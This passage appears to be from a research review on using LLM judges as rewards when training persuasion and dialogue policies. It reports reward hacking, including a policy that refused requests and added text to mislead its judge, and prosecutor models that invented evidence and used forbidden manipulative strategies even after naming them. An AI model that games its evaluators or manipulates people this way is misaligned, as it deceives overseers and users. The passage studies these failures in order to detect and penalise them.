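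The published figures imply a chance agreement (p_e) of about 0.74, which is consistent with roughly one verdict in six being "yes". For the six most common strategies, agreement was 0.91 and kappa was 0.78. Those six make up 180 of the 330 verdicts but account for nearly all of the roughly 16 disagreements. The other five strategies apparently almost never occurred, so the check says little about whether the judge would recognise them.

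A kappa of 0.81 is high, but the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, and an unsure reviewer is likely to accept the judge's verdict. Having people label the games without seeing the verdicts would have been a harder test. The sample also included no games from models trained only to persuade, which used misaligned strategies the most.

The result is still mildly encouraging for adherence judges, because deciding whether an argument uses a named technique is similar to deciding whether a reply to Sophia mentions a shared memory. But this judge gave yes-or-no verdicts on whole games, while GRPO needs a judge that can separate eight similar replies. Landesberg's results showed that agreement can be good overall but poor within a group.

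Wei and colleagues also found that the judge couldn't reliably spot invented evidence when asked directly. Instead, they had it match the argument against the numbered evidence items and list any specific fact that appeared in none of them. An adherence judge could similarly quote the part of a reply that carries out each element of the strategy before giving a score.

Other judges rate the general quality of a persuader's strategy instead of checking each reply against a specific plan. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to persuade simulated people who had hidden reasons to resist. A judge read each whole conversation and gave the persuader's strategy a single score from 1 to 5, considering whether the persuader asked about concerns before arguing, chose arguments that fitted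 them, and changed approach after pushback. The persuader's prompt gave much the same advice, so the score partly reflects how well the persuader followed general instructions. But the judge had no turn-by-turn plan to check the replies against, so a persuader that improvised well within that advice could get a 5. In Wang and colleagues' system, the same improvisation would score poorly if it departed from the plan.

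Adding the strategy score to a reward for the outcome raised the share of conversations ending in full agreement from 24.2% to 35.8% across 120 test scenarios. The higher figure came from training step 80, and the same run had reached only 21.7% at step 60, so the choice of checkpoint mattered at least as much as the strategy score appeared to. Liu and colleagues did no human evaluation, so we don't know whether people would agree with the judge's ratings.

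### Training against the judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how training a policy on a judge's scores affects the judge's reliability. The researchers used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge in place of human opinion. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then used GRPO to train policies on the smaller judges' scores, with eight responses per prompt. They used the reference judge to check whether the policies had really improved.

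Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. Most policies trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from those judges, but their scores from the reference judge eventually fell. Neither a larger judge nor a penalty for drifting from the original model prevented this reward hacking, though the larger judge delayed it.

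Policies trained with reasoning judges also scored highly with the reference judge, but a Llama-3.1-8B policy did so by refusing requests and adding text that misled the judge into treating the refusal as the right response. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in all 100 outputs they inspected. They rewrote the judge's instructions several times to target the behaviour, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the same policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, close to the 92.4% scored by OpenAI's much stronger o3.

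Testing the judges before training would not have shown which ones would fail. The table gives their agreement with the reference judge on a fixed test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but also works for numerical scores. A value of 100 means perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement before policy training | Policies' final scores from the reference judge |
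|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, without examples of the reference judge's reasoning | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, with those examples | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, with those examples | 89.3 | high |

The reference judge gave low scores to policies trained with the judge that had the highest agreement, and high scores to policies trained with a judge that had one of the lowest. Even a high final score did not show that the responses were good, because the Llama policy got its scores by misleading the judges. Scores also rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps before climbing quickly, so the behaviour might not have appeared in a shorter experiment.

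Liu and colleagues tested pointwise and pairwise judges but no listwise ones. Listwise scoring may give the policy another way to exploit the judge, because the judge reads competing responses in the same prompt. In the pairwise experiment, the trained policy produced text that could lead GPT-4.1 to mark down the other response. In a group of eight, such text could affect seven competitors at once, and GRPO rewards a response for lowering the other scores as well as for raising its own.

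The social dialogue system shows no sign of anything so blatant, and the students who compared replies would presumably have noticed it. The policy might more subtly learn to repeat the strategy's own wording. If a reply tells Sophia "I acknowledge your feelings", a judge can easily match it to an element of the strategy, but a friend would find it stilted. The non-repetition factor wouldn't catch this, because it compares a reply only with the speaker's previous turn.

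### Does a more accurate judge train a better policy?

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) varied how a judge gives its verdicts and measured both the accuracy of those verdicts and the quality of the resulting policies. The judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, either marking each criterion true or false or rating it from 0 to 10. Majority votes by three stronger models served as the correct verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B graded the trained policies.

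Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. That is weak evidence on its own, since ratings would do at least that well 23% of the time by chance alone. With GPT-OSS-20B, the more capable of the two judges, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than its true-or-false verdicts in all four settings. Zhang and colleagues point out that ratings produced fewer ties, so GRPO could learn from more groups. Many differences between policies were small compared with the variation between runs.

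Accuracy probably still matters. In the published results, policies trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored higher than those trained with the less capable Qwen2.5-3B in 15 of 16 matched cases. However, the grader is from the same model family as GPT-OSS-20B and may share some of its preferences.

Two of the other experiments are relevant to an adherence prompt. Giving the verdict before the written critique led to the best policy in 12 of 16 settings, including all eight with the smaller judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate critique can anchor the verdict. This result may not apply to Wang and colleagues' judge, which writes its reasons first, because that judge is a large model and results for the order were mixed with GPT-OSS-20B.

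Checking all the criteria in one call, instead of one criterion per call, lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. Wang and colleagues' judge also has to weigh several elements at once, such as the five in the strategy for Sophia. A developer could ask about each element separately and add up the answers, which would still give a score from 0 to 5. This might make the judge more accurate about coverage, but it would take more calls, and the likely effect would need a separate score.

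### A bad plan, carried out well

Even an accurate adherence judge can reward bad behaviour. Suppose the strategy is to stop Sophia worrying by falsely telling her that the new friend is moving away. A reply that tells this lie convincingly follows the strategy and should score a 5. The scale also covers likely effects, so a plan that was bound to fail would score lower, but this lie might work.

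One reply to this objection is that other rewards should control which strategies the policy writes. In Wang and colleagues' ablation, removing the predicted-outcome reward hurt performance more than removing the adherence reward, so rewards for strategy content do influence the system. Whether they can prevent a bad plan depends on whether the plan is mistaken or manipulative.

Suppose the speaker is given a mistaken strategy, which is to describe how much fun the new friend is. The speaker's goal score starts at 6. If seven replies follow the strategy and lower the score to 4, while one doesn't follow it and raises the score to 7, the variance is about 0.98. The variance gate then selects the goal-completion reward, which is highest for the reply that didn't follow the strategy.

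But if all eight replies follow the harmful strategy and lower the score to 4, the variance is zero and the gate selects adherence. The policy then learns to imitate the reply that does so best. This safeguard depends on some replies not following the strategy, which should become rarer as the adherence training succeeds. The trial reward can still make the policy less likely to write such a strategy again, as long as the judge detects the harm in the trial reply.

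A manipulative plan that works is harder to prevent, because it also earns credit for reaching the goal. In Wei and colleagues' courtroom, a juror who started with a 10% belief in the defendant's guilt moved by an average of 0.49 when the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor was untrained, and by 0.86 after it had trained for 100 steps with the shift in belief as the main reward. Over the same training, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

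Wei and colleagues then looked for associations between 42 persuasion strategies and the juror's final belief, adjusting for differences between cases, prompts and models. Distorting evidence, inventing it and telling the juror what to believe were among the strategies most strongly associated with success. Logical argument was also associated with success, so the prosecutor could have improved honestly, but the reward did not distinguish honest persuasion from dishonest persuasion.

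Rewards based on a person's satisfaction have a similar weakness. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models using a judge's estimate of simulated users' satisfaction as the reward. Some of those users wanted approval for harmful choices. Larger models did less harm in a therapy setting, where both harmful and safe replies could earn high rewards. They did more harm when presented as general assistants giving advice, so a more capable policy isn't a dependable safeguard.

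Wang and colleagues' predicted-outcome score protects better against manipulation than goal completion alone, because it includes deductions for harmful side effects. But a deduction only helps if it outweighs the advantage of manipulating. If the judge predicted an outcome of 5 for the lie to Sophia and 3 for an honest apology, a one-point deduction would still leave the lie ahead, and a lie she was unlikely to discover might lose no points. The same judge model scores the strategies, the responses and the progress towards the goal, so a form of manipulation it doesn't recognise could pass all three checks.

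Comparing separate rewards can help detect some exploitation. In their persuasion study, Liu and colleagues reasoned that a policy gaming the outcome reward would probably score lower on strategy quality. In two of three training runs, the two rewards instead rose and fell together, with correlations of about 0.5. But honesty wasn't among the judge's three main criteria, so a persuader that found and exploited someone's weak point could raise both rewards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't detect failures outside the judge's criteria.

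### Penalising misaligned strategies

Wei and colleagues first tried telling the prosecutor which strategies were forbidden. Before reinforcement learning, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The benefit faded once training rewarded persuasion. In some cases, the model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway. A reward for adherence is meant to close this gap between instructions and actions.

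They then subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r = \text{belief shift} + 0.1 \times \text{format score} - 0.3 \times n$$

Here n is the number of different misaligned strategies that the judge finds in a game, and the format score rewards answers in the required layout. After 200 training steps, the penalty reduced misaligned strategies by 56.7% for the smaller model and 55.3% for the larger one. When the models first learned from GPT-5.4-mini examples with no misaligned strategies, the reductions were 72.1% and 60.5%.

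The use of coercive strategies fell more than the use of strategies that distorted the facts. This may be partly because the penalty counts each strategy only once per game. A prosecutor that cuts its invented claims from six to one still receives the full 0.3 penalty for inventing evidence. Penalizing each claim separately would reward that improvement.

The penalty also made the prosecutors less persuasive. The shift in the juror's belief grew by 27.3% and 26.0% over training for the two models, compared with about 76% and 132% without a penalty, although the models trained without one had a different prompt. When the models first learned from clean examples, the gains were 31.0% and 48.5%, which recovered some of the loss. A developer who wants honest persuasion can accept some loss, since part of the original gain came from invented evidence.

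A more serious concern is that one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played the juror, set the penalty and measured the result, so the prosecutors might have learned to use misaligned strategies in ways it missed. The human check is somewhat reassuring because it included games from penalised models at step 100, but the reviewers saw the judge's verdicts, and the main results come from step 200. Blind human labels for the final models would be a better test.

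Wei and colleagues also trained prosecutors to recognise invented claims. The prosecutors became nearly perfectly accurate at this but used about as many misaligned strategies as before, so being able to detect fabrication was not enough without a reward for avoiding it.

In a system that writes strategies before responses, a developer could apply the penalty to both. Penalising strategies before selection would make the policy less likely to be trained to carry out a manipulative plan. Responses would need their own penalty, whichever reward the variance gate selects, because a response can add a lie that was not in the strategy.
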